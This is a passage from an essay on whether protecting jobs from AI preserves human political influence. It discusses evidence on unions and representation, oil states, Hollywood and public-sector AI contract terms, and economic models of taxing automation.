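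After a law passed, turnout in presidential elections fell by about 2 percentage points relative to the county across the border, and the Democratic share of the vote fell by 3.5 points. The results were similar when the researchers accounted for strict voter identification laws, which some of the same states had passed. The turnout result was less certain when they left out the 1980 and 1984 elections. Unions' share of campaign contributions fell by about 1.25 points, and likely Democratic voters reported fewer contacts urging them to vote.

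Feigenbaum and colleagues also found that fewer people from working-class backgrounds served in state legislatures and Congress, and that state policy became more conservative. The policy finding is less certain because state policy applies statewide, so it can't be tested by comparing neighbouring counties. The shift also doesn't show that workers who wanted more conservative policy lost influence. The fall in turnout is better evidence that ordinary people had less say.

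Employers needed their workers just as much after these laws as before. The laws instead reduced the money and organisation that turned workers' common interests into political pressure. AI would probably weaken unions in a similar way if it cut their membership. But the study can't show whether being needed gives people influence apart from the organisations they build at work. A 2-point drop in turnout is also far from disempowerment.

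*Reducing Unequal Representation* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2020) looked more directly at whom politicians listen to by matching the opinions of 223,000 Americans to votes in the House of Representatives. Where union membership was one standard deviation higher, legislators were 6 to 8 percentage points more responsive to poorer constituents. In districts with relatively strong unions, they responded about equally to rich and poor.

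Strong unions might be a result of responsive politics rather than a cause. *Curbing Unequal Representation* (2019), an earlier version of the study, addresses this by using mining jobs in the 1950s to isolate differences in union strength that recent politics had not caused. Almost all American coal and metal mines had unions in the middle of the twentieth century, geology largely decided where the mines were, and unions then spread from mining to other local industries. The result held under this test, but it still depends on the assumption that old mining districts don't differ in some other way that affects how their representatives vote.

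The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, however, concluded in 2014 that mass organisations, including unions, had little or no independent influence on national policy. Becher and Stegmueller's result may differ because they looked at individual legislators and their districts.

The mining result is partly encouraging, because union organisation that began in mining still mattered 50 years later. But it lasted by spreading to other industries that needed workers. If AI reduced the need for workers in most industries at once, unions would have far fewer industries to spread to.

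### Evidence from oil states

States funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call rentier states, come closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their governments receive money without needing most people's work. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive generous benefits, but have almost no say in who governs them.

In 2001 Michael Ross published a study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He found tentative support for three explanations: governments used low taxes and high spending to reduce demands for a say in politics, they built up their security forces, and their people did not move into the industrial and service jobs that elsewhere had helped people press for democracy.

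Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. Oil states may therefore be undemocratic for reasons that predate oil. In 2014, Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of the profits. Given this disagreement, there is moderate support at best for the idea that a government's source of money determines how it treats its people.

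Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Today's rich democracies look more like Norway than like a new state built on oil, so their institutions might survive a large shift from taxing wages to taxing AI. But oil states have always needed some workers. In 1978 a strike by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income and helped bring him down. A state that could run its industries and army with AI would be safe from that kind of strike, but no such state has existed so far.

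### Objections

People do not need a job to vote. If half the electorate lost its work, the jobless would become the largest voting bloc, and a politician who ignored them would probably lose the next election. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but have less influence on government, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them and to write and carry out laws. That is possible, but voters could still remove politicians who governed badly with AI's help.

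Their argument is stronger when someone tries to break the rules. Today, a president who wants to ignore a lost election needs officials, police and soldiers to go along with it. If machines did that work, far fewer people would be able to uphold the law, even if the law were just as clear. Votes therefore protect people well against neglect as long as those in power respect the result, but less well against a leader who doesn't.

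Many people without jobs, including retired people, already have plenty of political influence. In the 2020 US presidential election, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, and politicians of both parties are wary of cutting state pensions. But retired people have savings and strong organisations, and they can point to the taxes they paid while they worked. They also live in a country where most younger adults still work. Their success is good evidence that voting and organisation can replace a job as a source of influence, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a country where hardly anyone is needed for work.

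Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, doubts that markets will force people to hand control to AI. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he argues that the economy is ultimately about what humans value. Gold, for example, is valuable largely because other people value it, and AI can't stop people from caring about one another's opinions. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of an economy that serves only machines, but it is less reassuring for ordinary people, because their influence on markets depends on how much they can spend. If a few thousand owners received most of the income, the economy would still serve human values, but mostly those of the owners.

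Barak worries that concentrated power, in the hands of a few organisations or of AI itself, could be the "default path", and wants people to prevent it through checks and balances and by spreading access to AI widely. He therefore disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mostly about how hard the outcome is to avoid. They think those who hold back will lose out to competitors, while he thinks people and legislators can still choose to give up some efficiency for the sake of freedom.

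A more sceptical objection is that institutions never served the public well, so there is little to lose. The political scientist Larry Bartels found in 2008 that US senators responded much more to affluent constituents than to middle-income ones, and hardly at all to the poor. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people fairly well, but many poor Americans might dispute even that. Still, an unequal system can become much worse. Becher and Stegmueller found that representation is more equal where unions are stronger, which suggests that the public does have something to lose.

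People can be badly needed and still have no influence. The American South depended on enslaved workers for its main export, cotton, and gave them no rights. After the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century, many peasants in the west gained higher pay and more freedom, but over the following centuries lords in much of the east tied peasants more firmly to the land. Needing workers gave lords a reason to coerce them as well as a reason to bargain. Being needed gives people influence only if they are free to refuse to work, and usually only if enough of them can refuse together.

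## Whether protecting jobs actually preserves human influence

Even if being needed for work gives people influence, a rule that reserves work for people may not preserve that influence. Employers can stop relying on what workers know or decide but keep them on the payroll. A rule may also cover so few workers that most employers can still replace people with AI.

### How protection could help

Institutions can go back to relying on people only if some people still know how to do the work. A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń followed doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before that, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Over three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised and the patients may have differed, but it suggests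 that skills can fade quickly. Keeping the doctors employed would not prevent this unless they also did some examinations unaided.

People who still do the work can also object to how an institution uses a system. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare department used a crude automated calculation to demand money from benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about the faults in the scheme, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The government later had to refund or cancel about 470,000 debts. The department had staff who understood the work well enough to notice the problem, but they did not have the power to stop it.

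A union can act on objections that an employer would ignore from one person. When Spirit Airlines collapsed in 2026, it sold employee records, including tax forms and millions of emails, to Google for $10 million. The flight attendants' union fought the sale, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. A judge approved it anyway, but by then Google had agreed to a privacy covenant meant to anonymise the data. A flight attendant objecting alone would probably have achieved less.

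Protecting one occupation may also give lawmakers time to pass a law that covers everyone. The contract that actors won in 2023 requires studios to get their consent before using a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of their voice or likeness. In 2024 California passed a law, promoted by the actors' union, that gives some of this protection to performers outside the union. Under the law, a clause that lets a replica replace someone's work is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

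### How few workers have protection

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers and 32.2 per cent of public-sector workers belonged to unions in 2024. Union contracts covered about 11 per cent of all workers, including some non-members. About a fifth of jobs require a licence or certificate. Fewer than a third of American workers have either kind of protection, even counting twice those who have both, such as many nurses and teachers. Most of these contracts and licences place no specific limit on AI.

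Union coverage is especially low in the office work that AI does well. Marty Manley, a former union organiser writing for the conservative think tank American Compass, puts coverage at about 18 per cent in utilities and 16 per cent in transportation, but less than 2 per cent in finance, insurance, software and professional services. He estimates that unions organise between 40,000 and 90,000 new private-sector workers a year, out of 135 million. At 90,000 a year, and with no losses elsewhere, unions would need 15 years to raise coverage by one percentage point.

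### How protected work leaks away

Protected workers can lose influence when customers take their business to firms or places without the protection. From 1947, Britain reserved dock work at most of its ports for registered dockers. When containers arrived in the late 1960s, the dockers' union refused for more than two years to handle them at Tilbury, near London. The dockers had real power to refuse, but it gave them much less influence once shipping lines could use Felixstowe, a small port outside the scheme that grew into Britain's largest container port.

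Manley argues that American labour law makes this worse because unions can bargain, at best, with one company at a time. A company that accepts limits on technology risks losing business to rivals that don't, so it has good reason to avoid discussing limits. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* favours agreements for whole industries. These would reduce the risk of losing business to American rivals, though work could still go abroad.

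Making labour scarcer can also speed up automation. The bracero programme brought Mexicans to the United States for seasonal farm work until 1964. The US government ended it largely to improve pay for American farmworkers, shutting out almost half a million workers. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that farm pay afterwards rose no faster in the states that had relied most on these workers than in other states. Growers had turned to machines where they could, notably for tomatoes, and grew less of some crops that machines couldn't yet harvest. Once such a machine exists, employers elsewhere can buy it too, including those whose workers were never protected.

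### How protected work becomes empty

A contract can save the jobs of current workers without saving the occupation. In 1974, New York's newspaper printers allowed the New York Times and the Daily News to automate typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 of them. The printers kept their incomes, but the papers had little reason to replace anyone who retired. If 5 per cent of a protected workforce leaves each year and the employer hires nobody, about 60 of every 100 workers remain after ten years and 36 after twenty.

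AI may be having a similar effect without any such deal. In a 2025 study of records of 62 million American workers, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI, relative to other companies. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than dismissals, so a contract that only bans layoffs would not have prevented most of it. With fewer junior workers, an occupation would lose the people who were supposed to learn its skills and keep its union going.

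A person may also keep a job while a system makes the decisions. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna, using software that flagged claims in bulk, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a way to pay routine claims faster. Even if a rule requires a doctor's approval, nobody can exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds.

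People who take longer may still follow a system's mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20. These were test readings rather than real diagnoses, but they suggest that the least experienced reviewers, who might most need a job to learn in, are also the least able to check a system independently.

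But reviewers do not always defer. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some of the software's risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where rejecting it needed a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and other records. To correct a system's errors, a reviewer probably needs information that the system has missed or misread, and enough time and authority to act on it.

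In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable. A job in which a person only nominally oversees an AI may therefore be worse for human influence than an openly automated decision, since the public would at least know whom to blame if the decision were openly automated.

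### What Hollywood's unions won

Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won some of the most detailed limits on it in any American contract. They had an advantage that most unions lack, because the big studios and streaming services bargain together. A limit therefore applies to all of these companies, and none can undercut the others by refusing it.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Writers Guild of America, describes the terms for writers. If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script, it must disclose the script's origin, treat the writer as the first author, and pay more than the rewrite fee. Studios cannot make writers use AI, and writers need the studio's consent to use it.

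The rule on AI drafts mostly protects writers' pay and credit. It removes one financial reason to generate a script with AI, but the studio still decides which films to make. The right not to use AI gives writers more influence because they keep control over how they work. Staffing rules may help too. The 2026 contract requires more streaming series to employ two writers, besides the head writer, during production. Those writers can defend or change the script on set if the people in charge listen.

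The new contract adds little on AI. WGA's summary explains that a studio must notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* points out that the studios don't have to pay anything, and suggests that writers traded stronger AI terms for $321 million in health funding. WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* instead says that the guild accepted a four-year contract to get the health money. The guild may have made both concessions, but either way, a shrinking industry had already strained the health fund, so the guild had to use much of its bargaining power on a benefit for its own members and their families.

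Actors gained more. Their 2023 contract requires studios to give a reasonably specific description of how they will use a replica and to get separate consent for nearly every use, according to the actors' union's guide, SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*. Studios also cannot use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required number of real ones. But a studio may refuse to hire someone who won't agree to be scanned. A star could probably refuse and keep the part, while an unknown actor with two lines probably couldn't.

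The 2026 negotiations focused on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not based on a particular actor. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, observers expected the union to ask studios to pay as much for a synthetic performer as for a human one, with the money going into a compensation fund. The studios rejected this and instead agreed not to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a real actor and a replica of one. Producers must notify the union and bargain over each case. If they cannot agree, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay.

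The contract does not define "significant additional value", so in a dispute an arbitrator will decide what it means. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects each case to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter studios. He may be right for now, but the deterrent will weaken if using synthetic performers comes to save studios more than a month's delay costs them, or if a few rulings make the outcome easy to predict.

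TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that the new contract forbids studios from using digital replicas to replace striking performers. Under the 2023 terms, a studio could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had already consented to that use. The new ban protects actors' leverage more than any other clause, because without it studios could use actors' own replicas to help break their strike. Studios might still try to replace strikers with synthetic performers, and the union has given up the right to strike over AI until 2030.

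It is less clear how much control ordinary members gained. The contract won 91.4 per cent of the vote, but only 19.3 per cent of eligible members voted, according to RedShark News, so fewer than 18 per cent of all eligible members voted for it. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, notes that everyone expected it to pass, which may explain the low turnout. But most of the new power belongs to union officials, who decide which uses of AI to challenge.

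People outside the unions benefit mainly through legislation. SAG-AFTRA admits that it cannot control companies it doesn't bargain with, which may include small or foreign studios. But it also backed a New York law that makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers, and the writers' guild has endorsed a federal bill on labelling AI content. Labels help even audiences who have no interest in protecting actors. The guild also supports copyright lawsuits against AI companies, but the public benefit of these is more mixed, since a win could bring other authors money but might also make AI services more expensive.

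### What government unions have asked for

The public has more at stake in who runs a benefit office than in who writes a television series. Government employees carry out the state's decisions, and some could refuse an unlawful one. However, their unions have won much less protection from AI than Hollywood's unions have.

In Michigan, SEIU Local 517M wants the state to apply its contracting rules when AI does employees' work. The task force reviewing those rules includes one member from each union and five chosen by the state office that negotiates with the unions, according to the Mackinac Center. The state's personnel director chairs the task force, which can only recommend changes. Reitz warns that governments may need "union permission" to use AI, but the Civil Service Commission manages the rules, so it would gain more control than the union. Agencies might have to justify replacing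 an employee with software, which could help the public if the commission considered service quality as well as the number of jobs.

Washington State considered going further with House Bill 1622. According to the Washington State Legislature's analysis, the bill would have required public employers to bargain over decisions to adopt or modify AI if those decisions affected wages, hours or other terms of employment. A 2002 law forbids many state employees to bargain over technology. April Sims, president of the state's labour council, told Spokane Public Radio's *WA Legislature to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025) that unions currently bargain over the effects of new technology after an agency has introduced it. The bill would have required bargaining beforehand, when the system is easier to change. Business groups and city officials objected that this would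 give employees too much power and delay innovation.

City Journal exaggerated when it called the proposal an "effective veto" for unions over automation of their members' work, because a duty to bargain requires an employer to negotiate in good faith but not to agree. Bargaining can still take long enough to kill a project, so the critics' concern about delay is reasonable. The bill also had some bipartisan support. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* lists the committee's senior Republican among seven members who recommended it, while two others made no recommendation. The bill reached the Senate in March 2025 but died a year later, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB1622* (2025).

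The bill's main weakness as a protection for the public was that it would have required an agency to bargain only if AI affected employees' working conditions, whatever its effect on anyone else. A safe system that reduced overtime would have counted, while a system that wrongly refused benefits to thousands of people might not have if staff kept the same hours and duties. Australia's debt calculation would probably have counted, because it took over checks that officials used to make, and a union might then have raised the faults before the scheme began. In that case, the public would have benefited because its interests happened to match the staff's.

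Washington's unions now support a bill that doesn't depend on this coincidence. It would stop employers from selling workers' emails and messages to train AI, even with the names removed. Cherika Carter, of the state's labour council, wants it to protect "every worker, whether they have a union or not", Wilkins reports. The bill would give employees some control over what employers do with records of their work, but it would not reserve work for anyone.

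### Unions that gain from AI

Some unions are helping to build the infrastructure that may replace other unions' members. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that the building trades are already benefiting from the data-centre boom, while other unions are seeking more protection from AI. Wheaton, the labour scholar at Cornell, told Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain."

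The building unions have leverage because AI companies urgently need electricians. They could make their support depend on training for displaced workers, or on limits to how companies use AI. So far, their alliance with OpenAI and Blackstone has affected other workers mainly by helping the companies build faster. The electricians' leverage is likely to shrink when the construction boom ends, because building a data centre takes far more workers than running one.

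The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, has a broader programme. Bomey reports that it wants states to restrict AI surveillance of workers and require human oversight of health-care decisions. That oversight would also benefit patients, at least if the reviewers had enough time to consider each decision. But the federation has to keep both electricians and office workers as members, so it may find it easier to agree on these safeguards than on whether to slow AI down.

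### Decision, refusal or income

One way to judge a rule that protects jobs is to ask whether it preserves workers' power to decide, their power to refuse, or only their income. Workers have the power to decide if judging a case differently would change the outcome. They have the power to refuse if withholding their work would cause the employer real difficulty and they could realistically bear the consequences. If they have neither power, the rule preserves only their income, and it then matters whether anyone outside the occupation also benefits.

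| Rule or practice | What it preserves | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime jobs for New York printers | Income | Hardly anyone outside the printers' families |
| First-author pay for writers given AI drafts | Income and credit | Audiences, if studios commission more human scripts |
| Writers' right not to use AI | A decision about how to write | Audiences who value human writing |
| Actors' consent to replicas | A power to refuse, mostly for those whom studios badly want | Performers outside the union, where state law gives similar rights |
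| No replicas of striking actors | A power to refuse together | Other film workers, if they too could strike more effectively |
| Washington's failed bargaining bill | A say in decisions, without a veto | Residents, where their interests match those of staff |
| Doctors approving bulk rejections in seconds | Income | Nobody |

An income gives people some influence because it lets them pay union dues, support a campaign or survive a strike. A union that has kept its members employed may also later win something for others. But a public pension or a basic income could also provide money, without requiring anyone to pretend that a person is making a decision. If a rule preserves only an income, its defenders should have to show why the public should pay for that income through a reserved job.

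Employers and regulators can test whether a reviewer still influences decisions by inserting cases with known errors, then recording how many the reviewer catches and whether managers accept the corrections. A reviewer who catches few errors might need more time or better information. If the results stayed poor after those changes, the job would be hard to defend as a check on the system.

Some rules can give workers influence without reserving any jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* lists limits on surveillance among the safeguards unions have already won. Employees who know that software is not reading their messages may find it easier to organise or report wrongdoing. In Germany, elected works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff, and employees of large companies elect some members of the supervisory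 board. Manley cites research on board representation in Germany and Scandinavia that found no increase in pay, output or layoffs, but some increase in investment. Employers therefore have little reason to fear board representation, though the lack of a pay increase also suggests that a few board seats give workers only modest power.

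## When slowing automation is worth its cost

An economist who places no value on human influence can still favour slower automation, because workers who lose one kind of work can have difficulty moving into another. They can't buy insurance against the automation of their occupation, banks rarely lend against a job that someone hopes to find, and changing occupation takes time. Slower automation gives more workers a chance to prepare, but customers wait longer for cheaper services.

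Moving out of jobs disrupted by automation can take workers most of a career. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and production workers. By 2007 their wages had fallen by 16 per cent relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. From the size of this loss, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 per cent of workers in disrupted jobs moved to unaffected work each year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be in disrupted jobs after ten years. Few could have lived on savings in the meantime, since the median American household had only $1,714 in readily available money in 2010.

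### A delay in two periods

Suppose software could replace 1,000 claims clerks who each earn $40,000 a year. The software would cost $19,000 a year for each clerk it replaced, so customers would save $21,000 per clerk each year. A clerk who lost the job now would earn $20,000 from temporary work this year and start a new $40,000 job next year. If the government delayed the software by a year, clerks could look for their next job while still employed.

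| What happens | Clerk's income, year 1 | Clerk's income, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software arrives now | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| One-year delay, clerk finds a new job in time | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| One-year delay, clerk does not | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Delaying automation by a year gains $20,000 for a clerk who finds another job before the delay ends. A clerk who doesn't find one gains nothing, because the same loss comes a year later. If 80 per cent find jobs in time, clerks gain $16,000 on average while customers lose $21,000 per clerk, so the delay does more harm than good when measured in dollars alone.

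But a dollar matters more to someone whose income has just halved, and who can't borrow, than to customers who each lose a few dollars. If it matters one and a half times as much, the clerks' gain counts as $24,000 and the delay is worth its cost. If only 40 per cent of the clerks find a new job in time, the gain counts as $12,000 and the delay does more harm than good. The delay breaks even if 70 per cent find one in time.

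The example leaves out saving, which would help clerks who know when the software is coming. Even so, most of the benefit of a delay depends on workers using the time to move to other jobs. A rule that permanently protected the clerks' jobs would give them little reason to look for new ones.

### Taxing robots to narrow wage gaps

Economists mostly study taxes on automation rather than bans, because a tax raises money and still allows the most valuable uses. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) ask how large such a tax should be if robots widen the gap between high and low wages. They assume that the government can tax people by income but not by occupation. If it could compensate exactly the workers whom robots harm, it would have no reason to tax robots.

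Their formula adds up the following product over every level of the wage distribution:

t = Σ τ × (x/R) × ε<sub>H</sub>/(1 + ε<sub>M</sub>) × η

Here t is the tax on robots, τ is the income tax rate on an extra dollar, x is what people at that level earn, and R is total spending on robots. The two ε terms measure how much more people work when their pay rises, with and without adjusting for the fact that higher pay makes them richer. The last term, η, is the percentage by which wage gaps widen when the number of robots rises by 1 per cent.

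Fewer robots mean narrower wage gaps. If the government then adjusts the income tax so that everyone is as well off as before, people work slightly more and pay more income tax. The best robot tax balances that extra revenue against the revenue lost on robots that firms no longer buy. If robots changed all wages by the same percentage, both η and the best robot tax would be zero.

Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft uses evidence on American industrial robots from 1990 to 2007 to estimate that the best tax on robots is about 4.3 per cent, with a range from 3.8 to 6.4 per cent. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent for the version that a journal later published. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

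This tax responds to lasting inequality, so it need not end when displaced workers have found new jobs. In one of Costinot and Werning's examples, however, the tax shrinks as robots improve, even though inequality keeps growing, because each additional robot adds less to inequality. Costinot and Werning also find that where income taxes are badly set, correcting them does far more good than taxing machines.

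### Losses that come before the gains

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that even a government that doesn't care about inequality should slow automation. In their model, workers in automated occupations get only occasional chances to move, may be unemployed in between, and are less productive in the new occupation. Their income drops and then partly recovers, so they would like to borrow, but can't.

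A firm that automates compares costs now with profits later at the market interest rate. For a worker who is behind on the rent, a dollar this year may be worth three dollars in five years' time. The firm therefore ignores how badly timed the worker's loss is. Slower automation can help displaced workers without harming anyone else if

∫₀ᵀ e<sup>−ρt</sup> × [D(t) − O(t)] × Δ(t) dt > 0

where T is the time at which displaced workers stop moving, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and Δ(t) is the extra income displaced workers have at time t because firms automate less. D(t) is the value they place on a dollar at time t relative to a dollar at T, and O(t) is the same for other workers. If everyone could borrow freely, D and O would be equal and the argument would fail. It would also fail if workers could move instantly, because their loss would then be permanent and borrowing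 wouldn't help.

Slowing automation without harming other workers requires a second policy that limits how many displaced workers compete with them. Beraja and Zorzi leave that policy out when they estimate the size of the effect, so some people lose. In their simulation of American routine jobs since 1980, automation takes 16 years to get halfway without a tax on investment in automation and 22 years with the best such tax. That tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 6.5 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.8 per cent of their consumption, other workers lose about 0.2 per cent and later generations lose slightly less than 0.1 per cent.

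Cash could do the same for displaced workers, but it would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose jobs to imports.

Beraja and Zorzi think their argument is weaker for AI that works with language, because the people it displaces tend to be better paid and can borrow more easily. That may not hold for junior staff, who have had little time to save. AI could also easily spread faster than the automation of routine work, which took decades. That would strengthen their argument, since the gains from a tax were larger in simulations where wages in automated jobs fell behind faster than they really did.

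### Time to move

Lehr and Restrepo's model focuses on how many workers are still stuck in disrupted jobs. Their formula for the tax on a technology adds up a product for each group of workers:

τ = Σ (W/M) × (χ − 1) × φ

W is the group's total wages, M is spending on the technology, χ is the value of an extra dollar to the group relative to the average person, and φ is the percentage by which the group's wages fall when firms use 1 per cent more of the technology. If wages in disrupted jobs equal spending on the technology, a dollar is worth 20 per cent more to those workers than to the average person, and φ is 0.5, then those workers add 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 to the sum, a tax of 10 per cent. The tax falls to 5 per cent once half of them have left those jobs, and to zero in the long run, when everyone has moved or retired.

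For routine jobs, the best tax on automation starts at 7 to 16 per cent, depending on how well workers can save and share risks. It improves displaced workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the technology out altogether for about five years. A modest tax can do this because the machines are at first only slightly cheaper than people. For the same reason, little is lost by waiting. If workers respond to the tax by making less effort to move, it should end sooner.

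In Lehr and Restrepo's model, halving the pace at which the technology improved lowered welfare by 0.42 per cent, even with no tax in place. Unlike a tax, which raises money that the government can hand back, slower improvement only reduces what the machines produce.

Retraining may matter as much as the tax. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), displaced workers queue for a limited number of retraining places, and if AI spreads too fast, some give up and leave the workforce for good. Firms ignore how their layoffs lengthen the queue, so they adopt AI faster than is best for society. Better retraining raises the speed of adoption that is best for society.

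This assumes that workers have other work to move to. Forecasts of whether AI will leave enough other work "diverge sharply", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If AI doesn't, a temporary tax only postpones the loss, just as a delay does for clerks who find no new job.

### General and occupational brakes

These results support a small tax on automation wherever it displaces people. They offer much less support for reserving work for a particular occupation.

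A small tax on automation differs from a licensing rule partly in how much automation it stops. In the example with the claims clerks, a 7 per cent tax would add $1,330 to the $19,000 cost of the software, and the employer would still replace the clerks. A tax that small stops only automation that saves employers little money. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that this is the right kind to stop, since it displaces workers and adds little to productivity. A rule that only a licensed person may do the work blocks software whether it would save 5 per cent or 90 per cent.

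Occupational protection also tends to last, and a licence covers people who enter the occupation long after everyone knows what AI can do. Nothing in the models justifies protecting those people, because they could have chosen another occupation. Licences can also make it harder to move between occupations, when slow movement was the reason for slowing automation in the first place. For example, a displaced clerk who wants to become a dental assistant may first need a year of schooling.

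Then there is the matter of who gets help. A general tax slows automation for unorganised call-centre staff as well as for dockworkers, whereas union contracts reach very few office workers. Costinot and Werning show how easily the same mathematics can describe favouritism. If workers can't leave their sector and the government can't tax their pay, the protection a sector gets depends on

(weight on its workers ÷ average weight) − 1

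multiplied by how much the protection raises their earnings. A government might give a sector's workers extra weight because they are poor. In the lobbying models that lead to the same formula, it does so because they are organised.

Some union deals come closer to the policies that work best in the models. New York's newspaper printers won lifetime jobs, which did little for human influence but helped displaced workers better than a tax on typesetting machines would have. The deal compensated the people who stood to lose, excluded newcomers and ended by itself.

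### The case against freezing jobs

In *Betting on Humans* (2026), Anton Leicht and Dean W. Ball, who both write newsletters on AI policy, oppose job guarantees, compulsory reviews before layoffs and bans on automating existing occupations, which they consider "among the most damaging" policies. They argue that nobody knows which jobs AI will remove or what people will do instead, so employers and workers have to find out through many small experiments. A company will try fewer experiments if it can't dismiss the people it hired for the ones that fail. Freezing existing occupations also keeps companies organised as they are when a new technology may require them to reorganise completely.

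As evidence, they cite Europe, where dismissing a worker costs many times more than in the United States, and research by Philippe Aghion and others, which they summarise as showing that strict employment protection reduces innovation, the founding of new firms and movement between sectors. In one such study, published in 2023, Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen examined French firms with close to 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. Firms just below that size were less likely to innovate, and the researchers estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent.

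That is a real cost, but the study only partly fits Leicht and Ball's argument. The rules reduced only incremental innovation, while Leicht and Ball think European firms are good at gradual improvement and bad at radical change. However, Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found in 2014 that innovation rose in American states that adopted laws against unfair dismissal, perhaps because employees take more risks when an employer can't fire them and keep the rewards for itself. The research is also about dismissal, so it applies more directly to a contract that bans layoffs than to a medical licence, which doesn't stop a hospital from dismissing a doctor.

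Instead of freezing jobs, Leicht and Ball would move part of the tax burden from payrolls to investment in AI, without raising total revenue, so that the tax system no longer favours software over a junior employee. This is fairly close to the economists' proposals for slowing automation, since Beraja and Zorzi say that their own results may call only for smaller subsidies to automation. Leicht and Ball also want training designed with employers who have vacancies, and much faster employment statistics, with AI companies sharing what they know about how customers use their systems.

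Their boldest proposal is a subsidy for junior jobs. An employer could deduct 50 per cent of a new worker's wage from its taxable income in the first year, 40 per cent in the second, and so on for five years. Official statistics would determine which industries qualify, and the scheme would expire after perhaps a decade. The subsidy is meant to keep companies looking for ways to use young people until they have adapted to AI, because a law firm that stops hiring juniors will eventually have no one to promote to partner.

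American employers can already deduct wages. If the subsidy is an extra deduction, then at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, a $60,000 job would save the employer $6,300 in tax in the first year and $18,900 over five. That may not persuade a company to hire someone if software can do most of the work, and a start-up with no profits would save nothing at first. Employers would also get the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway. Leicht and Ball admit that companies might game the scheme, and that it would probably fail if firms don't want human oversight. Still, it would be general and temporary, and it wouldn't keep useful AI from anyone.

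### When the better brake is missing

A union can reply that its members are losing work now and that no government has offered them the economists' tax. Past aid to displaced workers gives this reply some force. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar workers lost to import competition, payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance rose by less than a cent. A government that wants to tax automation must also decide which software replaces workers and which helps them, and companies have an incentive to claim that theirs helps.

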